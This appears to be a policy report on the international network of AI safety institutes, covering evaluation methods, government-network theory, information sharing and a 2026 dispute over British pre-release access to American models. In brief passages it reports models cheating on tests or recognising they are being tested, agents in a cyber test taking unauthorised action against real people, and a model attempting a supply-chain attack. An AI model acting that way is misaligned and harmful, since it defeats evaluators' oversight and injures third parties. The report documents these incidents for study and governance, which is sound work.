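*Best Practice*, written by the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, turns some of the principles into instructions for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test models for businesses or governments. It covers automated evaluations, where software grades the answers, and assumes that the evaluator will use existing tests. It deals mainly with what a model can do, and less with how it tends to behave.

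The evaluator first decides why the evaluation is needed and defines exactly what to measure. For example, "ability to answer graduate-level science questions" is specific enough. The evaluator then surveys the available benchmarks and chooses one that measures this, is neither too easy nor too hard, and is unlikely to have been in the model's training data.

Next come the settings and prompts, which caused so much trouble in 2024. The members distinguish between grading, which should always be the same for every model, and the way a model produces its answers, which may have to vary. A prompt that suits one model may prevent another from showing what it can do. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting a prompt until the score rises may end up with a prompt that works only on those questions. The guidance therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

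1. two to five questions for a first look at how the model behaves;
2. about 70–80% of the questions for adjusting prompts and settings;
3. about 20–30% for the final score, which the evaluator should not look at until the adjustments are finished.

This is a good safeguard against self-deception, but it makes the final score less stable on small benchmarks. If a benchmark has 40 questions, the final score is based on only 8 to 12 of them, and a single answer moves it by roughly 8 to 12 percentage points. The members acknowledge that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more.

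The evaluator then writes the code and tries it on a small sample before running the full test, keeping complete logs. If a model grades the answers, people should check a representative sample of its grades. Finally, the evaluator looks for errors. The members advise reading transcripts for signs that the model cheated, for instance by finding the answers online, or recognised that it was being tested. Evaluators should also compare early results with published scores, because some providers run a model in a way that makes it perform worse.

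The guidance does not cover how to build a new evaluation, interpret results, attack a model's safeguards, or measure a model's tendencies. It also leaves out studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and assessments that need experts in a particular field. It excludes agents too, though much of its advice applies to them. It therefore omits the main subjects of the second and third exercises, safeguards and agents.

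### Has the work changed anything?

So far, the joint exercises have most clearly changed how the institutes themselves run tests. After the first exercise, they agreed on prompts and software in advance. After the second, they used two judge models instead of one, recorded more than a simple verdict and tried to keep human graders independent. The translated prompts from the second exercise are public, so outsiders can use them too.

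There is little sign that the Network's joint work has affected developers. Vij and colleagues drew lessons for developers, such as testing safeguards in every language that a model supports, but no developer appears to have publicly said that a Network exercise led it to change a model. Direct work with companies has achieved more. In September 2025, OpenAI said that it had fixed security flaws that the American institute found in its ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic said that British and American testing had helped it strengthen its safeguards. These results came from the institutes' access to particular companies and did not depend on the Network.

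Regulators and standards bodies have influenced the Network more than it has influenced them. The July 2026 guidance builds on NIST's draft and refers readers to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. No regulator or standards body seems to have adopted the Network's own text. The guidance may be too recent for that, but the first exercise is two years old.

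The output therefore seems modest. The institutes completed three exercises in nine months and then went more than a year without another, which is slow in a field where models change every few months. Adan and colleagues add a criticism about who benefits. They found that the leading institutes ran the models in every exercise, while Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the grading method. Kenya gained experience and credit, but not necessarily the ability to repeat the test alone. The reports may understate what the smaller participants did, and Canada's case suggests that national income alone does not explain the division of work.

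The usual defence is that comparable measurement has to come first. The first exercise strongly supports this. If three expert teams can differ by six points on school maths because of their software, governments cannot yet base a shared safety threshold on such scores. Technical staff can also agree on methods without asking their ministers to decide what counts as too dangerous.

But this defence only works if measurement is becoming more comparable, and the Network has not yet shown that it is. The members have not published the obvious test, in which several institutes would separately follow the July 2026 guidance on the same current model and compare their scores.

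## Why a network of technical agencies rather than a treaty or a UN body?

Governments have used both a treaty and the United Nations for other work on AI, but they left the comparison of tests to technical agencies. The Council of Europe opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it binds a state only after ratification. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a dialogue between governments, neither of which tests models. For testing, governments chose a form of cooperation that scholars had studied for decades in banking, securities and competition policy. Those scholars' arguments help explain why the choice was attractive and what it was unlikely to achieve.

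### The theory of government networks

A transgovernmental network is a group of specialised agencies from different states that cooperate regularly, without a treaty and largely outside foreign ministries. The best-known account is *The Real New World Order* (1997) by the legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter. She argued that globalisation was separating the state into its working parts, such as courts and regulators, rather than destroying it, and that these parts were dealing directly with similar bodies abroad.

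One of her main examples was the Basel Committee, a group of central bank governors. In 1988 they agreed on how much capital banks must hold against losses. No treaty had created the committee and its decisions were not legally binding, but the members applied them in their own countries.

Bank regulators could make agreements with each other because they already had authority over their own banks. They also had a reason to keep these agreements, since a national rule is easier to enforce when other countries have a similar one. Slaughter considered such networks fast and flexible. Agencies usually work through memoranda of understanding, which don't need a vote in the legislature, and the officials who agree on a policy also carry it out.

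*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009) notes that Kal Raustiala, another legal scholar, thought networks would complement treaties rather than replace them. Slaughter (2004) cites his argument that governments often find it easier to reach a formal agreement when their national rules converge. Networks can also do some of what a treaty would do where a treaty is politically impossible. On this view, the institutes' agreement on how to measure AI could be a step towards a later agreement on limits.

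### The standard objections

Slaughter (2004) later set out her critics' arguments at length in *A New World Order*. One is that agency officials share a professional outlook and may mistake political choices for technical ones. Another is that meeting abroad can free them from control at home. She cites the charge that Japanese officials used the Basel rules to gain more discretion over their own banks. She also describes a complaint from the campaign group Public Citizen that American agencies, which had to keep a public record and invite comments on their rules at home, did so only inconsistently when they negotiated common standards with foreign agencies.

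Another objection is that such networks tend to leave out poorer countries. The Basel Committee's members came almost entirely from rich countries, and a system that relies on experts favours the countries that have them. Slaughter accepted much of this, and added that admitting more countries does not solve the problem. Officials from weaker countries tend to absorb the methods of stronger ones, even through training they have asked for. These officials can respond by forming their own networks, as securities regulators in southern Africa did.

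Her remedies were fairly modest. She proposed that governments treat foreign contacts as an ordinary part of an official's job and hold the official to the same standards as at home. She also proposed that networks make their work visible, for instance on a common website, and that legislators form networks too.

Verdier (2009), in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, worried more that networks have too little power than that they have too much. He argued that they can solve simple coordination problems, where all the members gain from doing the same thing and don't much mind which. They tend to fail when a common rule would burden some countries more than others, or when a country could gain by quietly breaking it. Regulators then run into political limits at home, and the network cannot monitor or enforce what they agreed. Verdier found these weaknesses in three networks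 widely seen as successful, in securities, banking and competition policy.

The reply on the legal blog Opinio Juris did not really dispute this limit. It argued that critics should compare networks with the alternatives, since states also ignore treaties and large organisations with nearly universal membership often stall. It added that solving coordination problems is useful in itself. But it conceded that the Basel Committee and similar networks had done almost nothing about the financial crisis then under way, and that the G20 governments had led the response. Academic enthusiasm for networks later faded, as part of what *Coordination and Conflict* (Ahdieh, 2016) calls a "boom-and-bust cycle".

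### From banks to AI models

The Network has moved quickly, as the theory predicts. Its members first met six months after leaders endorsed the idea in Seoul, and by then three of them had finished a joint test. UN members committed to a scientific panel in September 2024 but did not appoint its experts until February 2026. Shared expertise has also been useful to the Network. The institutes found out why their maths scores differed by reading each other's code, which ambassadors could not have done.

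The central bankers in Basel could apply their agreement at home, but the institutes, apart from the EU's AI Office, would have to persuade another part of their government, or the developers, to apply theirs.

The Network's members have published principles on measurement but none on limits, which fits Verdier's distinction well. Deciding how many times to run a test or which settings to report is a coordination problem, in which every institute gains from a common answer. Deciding which models should stay unreleased is different because a strict limit would mainly burden the countries with the leading developers, above all the United States and China, and each would have an incentive to go ahead if the other held back.

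Coordinating in a crisis would be harder still. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI policy concentrates on preventing harm and neglects how governments and companies would act together if prevention failed. In nuclear safety and public health, states have agreed in advance on, for example, how to classify an incident or when to report one. Mengesha proposes a registry where developers, agencies and operators of critical infrastructure would file their plans for given scenarios, and suggests that sharing plans this way could greatly improve coordination even without legal commitments.

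That is encouraging for an informal network, but the registry would still need a public authority to run it, and the Network has no secretariat or budget. In a serious incident, leaders would probably take over, as they did in the financial crisis, and the institutes could tell them what a model can do.

Mengesha cites experiments based on climate policy in which players had to contribute enough money between them to avoid a disaster. When they did not know where the threshold for disaster lay, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it. If AI is similar, better measurement might make a political agreement more likely, but only if evaluations can locate such a threshold. At present, evaluations are a rough guide to real-world harm.

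The worry about officials escaping political control seems weaker here than in banking, because the Network's guidance is voluntary and ministers have intervened more than theory would suggest. Slaughter (2003), in *Global Government Networks, Global Information Agencies, and Disaggregated Democracy*, quotes a 1974 definition by the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, under which cabinets and chief executives do not closely guide transgovernmental relations. But a commerce secretary gave the American institute new goals in 2025, and the Network's change of name followed changes in London and Washington. Officials seem free to decide on prompts and scoring, but not on the purpose of the work.

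The same article by Slaughter separates networks that form inside an international organisation, those that leaders authorise, and those that agencies set up on their own. She considered the last kind the most worrying because nobody above the agencies has approved it. The Network's only authority from leaders is one sentence in the Seoul Statement. Public scrutiny is also limited. NIST invites comments on its own draft guidance, but the Network does not appear to have a comparable procedure.

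### What two policy papers recommended

In July 2024, before the Network first met, *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis et al., 2024) summarised an expert workshop held by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford. The participants thought that institutes could evaluate models, develop standards and coordinate outside testers, and that a network might connect this work across borders.

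On membership, the workshop discussed whether several countries in a region could share an institute. On the link to politics, it discussed how institutes should work with regulators, handle classified material and contribute to the international scientific report on AI safety, a British-commissioned expert review of the evidence. The memo set out questions and trade-offs as well as suggestions, so it is hard to tell how closely governments followed it. No shared regional institute has joined the Network since, although the EU's AI Office already represented a bloc.

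Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gave more specific advice that November. They wanted the Network to choose topics that were urgent, suited the institutes' skills and would benefit from joint work. They suggested evaluations, information sharing and standards for companies' safety frameworks, which describe the precautions a developer will take if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. But they thought the Network should not decide how much risk is acceptable, because that is mainly a question of values.

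They proposed a division of labour in which the Network would give the summits and the UN technical expertise and quicker procedures, and would benefit from their wider membership and greater legitimacy. The table compares the main recommendations with what happened.

| Subject | Recommendation in November 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Core members, associates and observers | No tiers announced; the same ten members |
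| China | Associate status, or observer seats for selected institutions and scientists | No Chinese member |
| Companies | Observer seats in some working groups | Present at the first meeting; no formal status announced |
| Unreleased models | No sharing across the whole Network for now | Followed; Britain and the US tested them separately |
| Evaluations | Joint work and shared good practice | Followed |
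| Safety frameworks | A common view of what makes a good one | No joint guidance published |
| Working groups | Permanent groups and short projects | Largely followed, through tracks and joint exercises |
| Secretariat and funds | A small secretariat and joint funding | Not followed; UK AISI coordinates |
| Other forums | Technical support for the summits and the UN | Meetings alongside summits; no formal UN role announced |

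The members followed the advice that their own staff could carry out, and mostly did not follow advice that required a political decision or a shared budget. The paper may not have influenced them, since the first joint test was already under way when the paper appeared, and companies had their own reasons for not wanting ten governments to handle an unreleased model.

The Network probably came closest to having observers at its San Francisco meeting, where NIST expected developers, academics, civil society leaders and scientists from non-member governments to join the technical experts. But an invitation to that meeting did not give non-member governments a right to attend later ones.

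Inviting China would also have raised the question of which organisation to invite. Ziosi and colleagues listed the Chinese AI Safety Network, a group of research organisations, as one body that might play a role similar to an institute's. Araujo and colleagues were doubtful, because the group seemed to have little government involvement and it was unclear whether it did any work beyond that of its members.

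### The alternatives in late 2026

Three other efforts partly overlap with the network: the AI summits that began at Bletchley, the two UN bodies, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025 (last row of the table).

| Forum | Membership | Mandate | Legal basis | Who sits for a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Nine countries and the EU | Compare and improve testing methods | A joint mission statement | Staff of an institute or ministry |
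| AI summits | Governments that the host invites | Political declarations and company pledges | None beyond each summit's texts | Leaders and ministers |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Yearly assessment of the evidence, without telling governments what to do | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | Nobody; the experts serve as individuals |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states, with companies and others taking part | Discussion, which the co-chairs summarise | The same resolution | A delegation that the government chooses |
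| World AI Cooperation Organization | States that choose to join | Cooperation on AI development, access and rules | An agreement between states, as is normal for such bodies | Representatives whom the government appoints |

Summits offer the best access to people with power, but they depend heavily on the host and the political mood. Adan and colleagues note that Britain invited Chinese officials to only some of the meetings at Bletchley. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain declined to. Summits also have no permanent staff to check whether participants keep the promises they make.

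Almost every country belongs to the UN, but neither of its two AI bodies combines technical expertise with national representation. Members of its scientific panel on AI are experts who do not speak for their countries. Governments are represented in its Dialogue on AI governance, though their delegates need not know anything about testing. Neither body has a right to examine unreleased models, and both mandates exclude military AI. The United States, home to many of the leading developers, voted in February 2026 against appointing the panel's members. The panel can still review published evidence, but without US government support it would probably struggle to get confidential information from American companies.

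China's proposal is the closest to a traditional international organisation. Premier Li Qiang presented it at Shanghai's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference, and China suggested the city as its headquarters. He stressed the need for developing countries to share in the technology. This purpose is broader than the Network's and probably more attractive to governments that have no frontier models to test but want affordable access to AI.

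The 2026 conference showed that China can attract political leaders. According to *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), the heads of state of Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Thailand attended, along with Nobel and Turing laureates and officials who work on AI governance. The article presents China as filling a gap left by the United States under President Trump. This view has some support, since none of those three countries belongs to the Network. But attending a conference doesn't mean accepting rules, and the American withdrawal is only partial. The United States hosted the Network's meeting in December 2025 and agreed to direct talks with China in 2026.

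Other reporting from 2026 describes a split between the US and China. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) was a background briefing for a policy dialogue that July. Two months later, ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that hopes for any global approach to safety depended on the two countries, each of which saw the other as the problem.

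The disagreement between the United States and China is reflected in the forums they choose. The Trump administration opposes giving international bodies control over AI but accepts technical cooperation with selected partners, which NIST presents as a way to counter authoritarian influence. That description would make it hard for China to join a group led by the United States. China prefers the UN and organisations of states, where it has a seat by right or sets the agenda. The United States would also struggle to accept rules from an organisation based in Shanghai.

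Slaughter saw this limit in 1997. She thought that networks could include officials from undemocratic countries, but that they depended on trust and a sense of common purpose and would not stop a conflict with China if one was coming.

### A small club or an open forum?

Supporters of a small club can point out that few governments are able to test frontier models. Work on dangerous abilities also requires secure computers and partners who keep secrets, and each new member adds a possible leak. A group of ten can agree on a method within months and publish it for everyone. Countries outside the group lose little, because they can use the results for free and nothing in them is binding. Those that want a voice in the politics of AI have the UN. If the likely alternative is a long negotiation that Washington or Beijing would block, the work might not get done at all if every country has to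 be included.

The argument for a treaty or UN body is that the Network's work also affects countries outside it. A cyberattack or an engineered disease could spread beyond the ten members, so other countries have a stake in which dangers the testers look for and in which languages. A voluntary method can also become binding in practice if regulators copy it or large customers demand it, and outsiders would then have to follow a text they had no part in writing. Kenya's limited part in the joint exercises suggests that membership does not fully solve this problem. China, whose developers release powerful models that anyone can download, is not a member. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, called the Network promising but asked whether it could effectively govern a technology so important to national security and competitiveness.

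Much of the case for technical agencies depends on whether measurement can be kept separate from politics. Adan and colleagues assume that it largely can, which is why they would leave decisions about acceptable risk to others. The record partly supports this assumption. Choosing how software extracts the answer to a maths problem doesn't involve anyone's values. But graders make a judgement on which societies differ when they decide whether a model's reply about violence or privacy is acceptable, and so do governments when they choose which danger to test first.

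It also matters whether anyone outside the Network has to follow its decisions. So far nobody seems to, so the objection is mostly about the future. Slaughter reached a similar view of networks in general. She thought the evidence that they were secret groups of rule-makers was weak, but that the fear would be more justified if they gained the power to make rules their members could enforce directly.

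The two sides also disagree about how serious the drawbacks of a larger membership would be. Testing unreleased models with dozens of governments would be unwise. Reviewing a document on how to report uncertainty is much less sensitive, and more reviewers might improve the document. Slaughter cited the Commonwealth and APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, as evidence that cooperation can include poorer countries without becoming as formal as the UN.

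On the present evidence, a small group of members is reasonably well suited to developing testing methods, but not to deciding how much danger the rest of the world should accept. The members could partly address this objection with little effort by publishing their drafts for comment or opening a working group to outside governments, neither of which requires a treaty.

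## What can institutes share with each other, and who decides?

An institute can give its testing software to any government, but not an unreleased model, which belongs to the developer and which the developer's own government may want to keep in the country. Most of what institutes could usefully share falls between these two cases, and someone other than the institute often decides whether it can be shared.

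### A proposal for sorting information

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal. It covers what the British and American institutes should pass on to the other members of the Network. Thurnherr focused on these two institutes because they had frontier developers in their countries and usually saw important information first.

She proposes that an institute ask whether each item could include a company's sensitive information, and whether a leak could help somebody build more capable models or put national security at risk. If both answers are clearly no, the institute should share the item with the Network by default. If either answer is yes, it should withhold the item for now, though it might still share it with a close ally. If an answer is unclear, the institute should decide case by case, according to its government's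 priorities.

The table applies her advice to six kinds of information. She has no separate categories for test questions or details of dangerous capabilities, so those rows are based on what she wrote about detailed methods and risk estimates.

| What an institute might share | Who controls it | What goes wrong if it leaks | Thurnherr's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods (standards, software) | The institute that wrote them | Very little | Share by default |
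| Test questions | The institute, or a security agency if they are classified | Developers can train models to pass; dangerous tasks can guide misuse | Case by case |
| Test results | The institute, within its agreement with the developer | Rivals learn which lines of research pay off; the developer may stop cooperating | Case by case after release; keep back before it |
| Details of dangerous capabilities | The institute and security agencies | Criminals or hostile states learn how to bring them out | Case by case |
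| Incident reports | The developer or institute that had the incident | Attackers learn where a company is weak and may steal a model | Share definitions; keep back detailed reports |
| Access to an unreleased model | The developer, unless its government steps in | Thieves or competitors get the model or its secrets | Keep back from the Network; perhaps share with an ally |

Thurnherr favors sharing partly because developers face fewer conflicting demands when institutes agree on methods, and so have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. Openness also reassures governments that face the risks of frontier models but can't examine the models themselves. It lets smaller institutes contribute their own research and spend less time repeating others' work. But she wants some duplication to continue, because results in a young science need to be checked.

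Her case for holding back is mostly about leaks. Testers need special techniques to find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, for example, and a criminal could use the same techniques to get that help. Safety research also tends to make models more reliable, and therefore more useful, so an institute can't just share the "safety" work and withhold the rest. Most institutes also depend on developers' trust because they have no power to demand information. A developer that sees its secrets passed around ten governments can stop providing them.

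The two questions are sensible, but they left five of Thurnherr's 14 categories of information in the uncertain middle group, including nearly everything about results. She recognised that the categories were too broad and that later work should divide them. She also warned that her advice depended on conditions that might not last, such as the privileged position of the British and American institutes.

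Judging by its list of publications, UK AISI has followed roughly this pattern. It gives away software such as Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an AI agent did. It has published results on named models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its May 2026 agreement with the Australian institute covers good practice and research findings. Its cooperation with the American institute has gone further. In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and UK AISI described their 2024 agreement as one to "share model access".

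UK AISI has been fairly open about its own incidents. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets a victim through software the victim relies on. This doesn't really contradict Thurnherr, who was worried about detailed reports of security breaches at the developers. An institute would need a developer's cooperation to publish those, whereas it can decide for itself to publish its own failures.

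### The request to keep models from British testers

Thurnherr treated Britain and the United States as a pair that would decide what to share with others, but in September 2026 the United States was deciding what Britain could have.

There had been some warning in June, when the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, but it couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In a House of Lords debate that month, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, said that people had known "for a while" that access to American models might be restricted.

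Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, with looser safeguards than usual and only for approved partners. The Financial Times then reported that the company had declined to submit the model to UK AISI, although similar American organisations had access. The technology journalist Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Ruberry (2026) noted in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that people in Britain feared the US government would soon be the only one reviewing frontier models.

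OpenAI was still cooperating at that point. On 9 September the Cabinet Office told the Press Association that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release the previous week, as reported in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises Politico's account, which says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office headed by Sean Cairncross.

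A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and also gave as a reason that "they're American companies and this has been our policy".

Politico judged that Anthropic appeared to have complied. The company wouldn't comment, but its launch announcement had described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and promised to work with the US government on extending access to others, including foreign partners. OpenAI's response is harder to establish. On 22 September, it had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to these releases, but neither company confirmed that it had kept them from British testers.

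Very little of this is official. According to a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), Politico relied on the senior official and another unnamed person. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The White House did not comment, and no text of the request is public. The firmest evidence is Anthropic's announcement, together with an acknowledgement by UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that his institute did not have access to the company's model.

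### Was the security reason a good one?

The concern has some merit. A model that is very good at finding software flaws could expose American systems before anyone has repaired them, and each extra tester is another place from which somebody could steal the model. UK AISI's incident showed that tests can go wrong, although the published accounts don't suggest that American officials gave this as a reason.

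But the argument supports testing in a certain order, and Britain also lost the chance to influence the decision to release Mythos 5.1. That chance had gone by 1 September, when Anthropic's American partners got the model and British testers were still waiting.

This was also probably not a long-standing American policy. The two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together in 2024, and UK AISI had seen GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier. American testers may have seen GPT-6 Astra first, so the policy could have been real but recent. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't check the policy against the rules.

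### The British response and the reversal

British ministers were restrained in public. When the leader of the Liberal Democrats asked about Mythos 5.1 in the House of Commons, Prime Minister Andy Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help to keep people safer. The Cabinet Office stressed that UK AISI was still working closely with developers, "including Anthropic".

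The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately to restore access, according to the Telegraph, which reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, repeated the report but had no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. Butcher (2026), citing the Telegraph in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, adds that the restored access covers Google DeepMind too. He writes that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing, but most accounts describe a request, and nobody has produced an order.

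The British government confirmed the outcome on the record the next day. Narayan said that Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access and that he was "very confident" it could test the latest models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). He was more careful about whether this would last, telling Bloomberg that a country that relies on somebody else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

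His caution seems justified, because the American government has not published its side of the arrangement. It may still expect its own testers to go first, and it may decide again with each new model.

In the month after the reversal, UK AISI published further work on Mythos 5 and on AI in biology, but no evaluation of a newly released frontier model. The institute may have run tests that it had not yet published, so its publications don't show whether the promised access had resumed in practice.

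### Whose consent counts

Formally, the developer and the institute decide on access to an unreleased model, and this access has been voluntary from the start. UK AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and Google DeepMind belongs to an American company. The dispute showed that the US government can in practice block access too, even if it only makes a request.

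The companies had reasons to take the White House's request seriously. Trump's order on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, but the export controls in June showed that the government had other powers and would use them at short notice. A company that had just lost its foreign customers for part of a month would probably not treat the next request as optional. Neither company has explained its reasoning, so this is an inference.

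The office that made the request is outside the Network. The American member is the institute inside NIST, whose staff had no authority to guarantee British access. The non-binding 2024 memorandum between the two countries didn't help either. A British minister settled the dispute with the American government, and none of the published accounts describes the Network as playing a part.

Britain's experience could be read more hopefully, since it won back the promise of access less than three weeks after Politico's report. UK AISI has more than a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), and Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. It gives developers free testing and the US government a second opinion. That probably gave the minister something to bargain with. Most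 other members would have less to offer. The 2024 assessment found that Canada's institute was likely to depend on Britain and the United States for access, so Canada could lose access if Britain did.

An institute that loses early access can still test models with published weights, because no government can keep those from it. In 2026, UK AISI found that two such Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. British testers with only public weights would therefore learn roughly half a year late what the best models could do. They would have no influence over the release, and by then attackers could already be using the same abilities.

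### The renewed partnership with Canada

On 13 October, the day after Narayan confirmed the reversal, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes that dates from May 2024. The renewal may not have been a reaction to the September dispute, because Britain was building up such arrangements before then. UK AISI made its agreement with Australia in May 2026 and published a joint statement with Germany in June.

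The *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (Cabinet Office, 2026) sets out the two governments' plans. They will work on compatible security standards and look for areas where international standards are needed. Their technical staff will regularly exchange information on the abilities of frontier models, new risks and evaluation methods. The governments are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

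The most distinctive part is that the two countries will share some sensitive information through "appropriate Five Eyes channels". The Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The Network has announced nothing comparable. The arrangement fits Thurnherr's advice to keep the most sensitive items for trusted allies, and it could let Britain warn Canada about a dangerous AI capability without telling the Network's eight other members. It also gives intelligence and security agencies a say in what the institutes can exchange. Because the United States belongs to the Five Eyes, Britain and Canada can't use these channels to bypass the US government.

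The announcement creates no legal duty and sets no budget or deadline. Either government could let the partnership lapse, and neither has committed to any joint tests. The announcement also contains no promise of access to unreleased models, which Britain and Canada could not have made on behalf of Anthropic or OpenAI. The two governments also cannot stop the White House from making the same request again.

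## Why is it hard to name one body to speak for a country?

During the September dispute over access to new models, Britain's testers had a well-established counterpart in the American institute, but another office in Washington made the decision that affected them. Such mismatches are common because speaking for a country on AI requires several kinds of power, and governments rarely give them all to one body.

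### What a representative may need

The body that speaks for a country most obviously needs technical knowledge. An agreement not to release models that can carry out serious cyberattacks settles very little until someone specifies the test, the settings and the score. The institutes' joint exercises showed how much a test result depends on these details.

A representative may also need the legal power to commit the state, so that a promise still holds after the person who made it has left. Political access matters during the talks, because a delegate who can't reach the president the same evening has to keep repeating instructions instead of making concessions. Finally, someone at home has to control how the agreement is carried out. If two governments promise to warn each other before a dangerous model comes out, each needs an office that can get the information from the developer and has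 permission to pass it on.

How many of these four things an official needs depends on the subject. Technical knowledge is nearly enough for comparing test methods, so the Network can do most of its work without ministers. The central bankers in Basel had technical knowledge and also controlled their own banks, so they did not need a treaty. An agreement to hold back certain models would require all four, and no institute has all of them.

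### Who can bind a state in law

Article 7 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out who can represent a state in making a treaty. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can do everything necessary to conclude one simply because of their office. Ambassadors can agree the text of a treaty with the country where they serve, and delegates to a conference can agree a text there, but their posts alone don't allow them to give their state's final consent.

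Anyone else normally needs "full powers", a document in which the state names the person who may negotiate, sign or consent on its behalf. Other governments can waive the document if their past practice or the circumstances show that they meant to accept the person as a representative. If someone without authority concludes a treaty anyway, the act has no legal effect under Article 8 until the state confirms it. The United States has never ratified the Convention, but it accepts much of it as customary law.

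These rules concern authority, not expertise. A foreign minister who has never seen an AI evaluation can bind a country to a treaty on evaluations, while the director of an AI safety institute needs a document granting that authority. In 2006, in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda, the International Court of Justice accepted that ministers with technical portfolios may sometimes bind their state by statements within their own field. But it found the statement at issue, by Rwanda's justice minister, too vague to bind Rwanda.

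An agency's memorandum is not normally legally binding, because the signatories don't intend it to be. But a document called a memorandum can still be a treaty, since the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties counts a written agreement between states under international law as a treaty "whatever its particular designation". Lawyers therefore look for signs of intention in the wording. A text in which governments "intend" to cooperate, like the British-American memorandum of 2024, usually creates no obligation. Gina Raimondo, who signed that memorandum as commerce secretary, would have needed full powers, a formal authorization to represent the state, to sign a treaty on the same subject.

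Under the US Case-Zablocki Act, an agency must consult the secretary of state before it concludes an international agreement, so the American institute could not turn one of its memoranda into a binding agreement by itself. Since 2023, the Act has also required the government to report significant non-binding arrangements to Congress.

Someone with full legal power to commit a country may still be unable to carry out the commitment alone. President Trump could, with the Senate's approval, commit the United States to a treaty on testing unreleased models. But federal testing of such models is voluntary, so to carry out the treaty he would need a new law, an existing power such as export controls, or the companies' cooperation.

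### The expertise-authority gap

*A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 briefing on US-China talks from the Asia Society's China research centre, gives the fullest account of this problem. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. The people who know most about evaluating AI models often lack regulatory or political authority, while those with authority lack the specialised skill to evaluate frontier models and often have not used their authority as part of a wider policy process.

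The Asia Society briefing also argues that two leaders' endorsement of talks on AI produces "a channel, not a process" if neither government has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds, reconcile economic and security interests and authorise the next step. Officials can communicate and may have a date for a meeting, but nobody does the work between meetings needed to reach an agreement and keep it going.

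The main evidence is a single case, the talks on AI that American and Chinese officials held in Geneva in May 2024. A National Security Council official and an acting State Department envoy led the American side. The talks did not continue after the change of president. The Asia Society mainly blames the choice of generalists over institutions that had technical capacity and authority. That may be right, but a new administration could easily have dropped the talks whoever had staffed them.

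The American institute, by comparison, survived the same change of president and continued to work with Britain. It had staff, methods and agreements with companies that the new administration could use. But it also had domestic work to do, so its survival is only weak evidence that technical bodies make diplomacy last.

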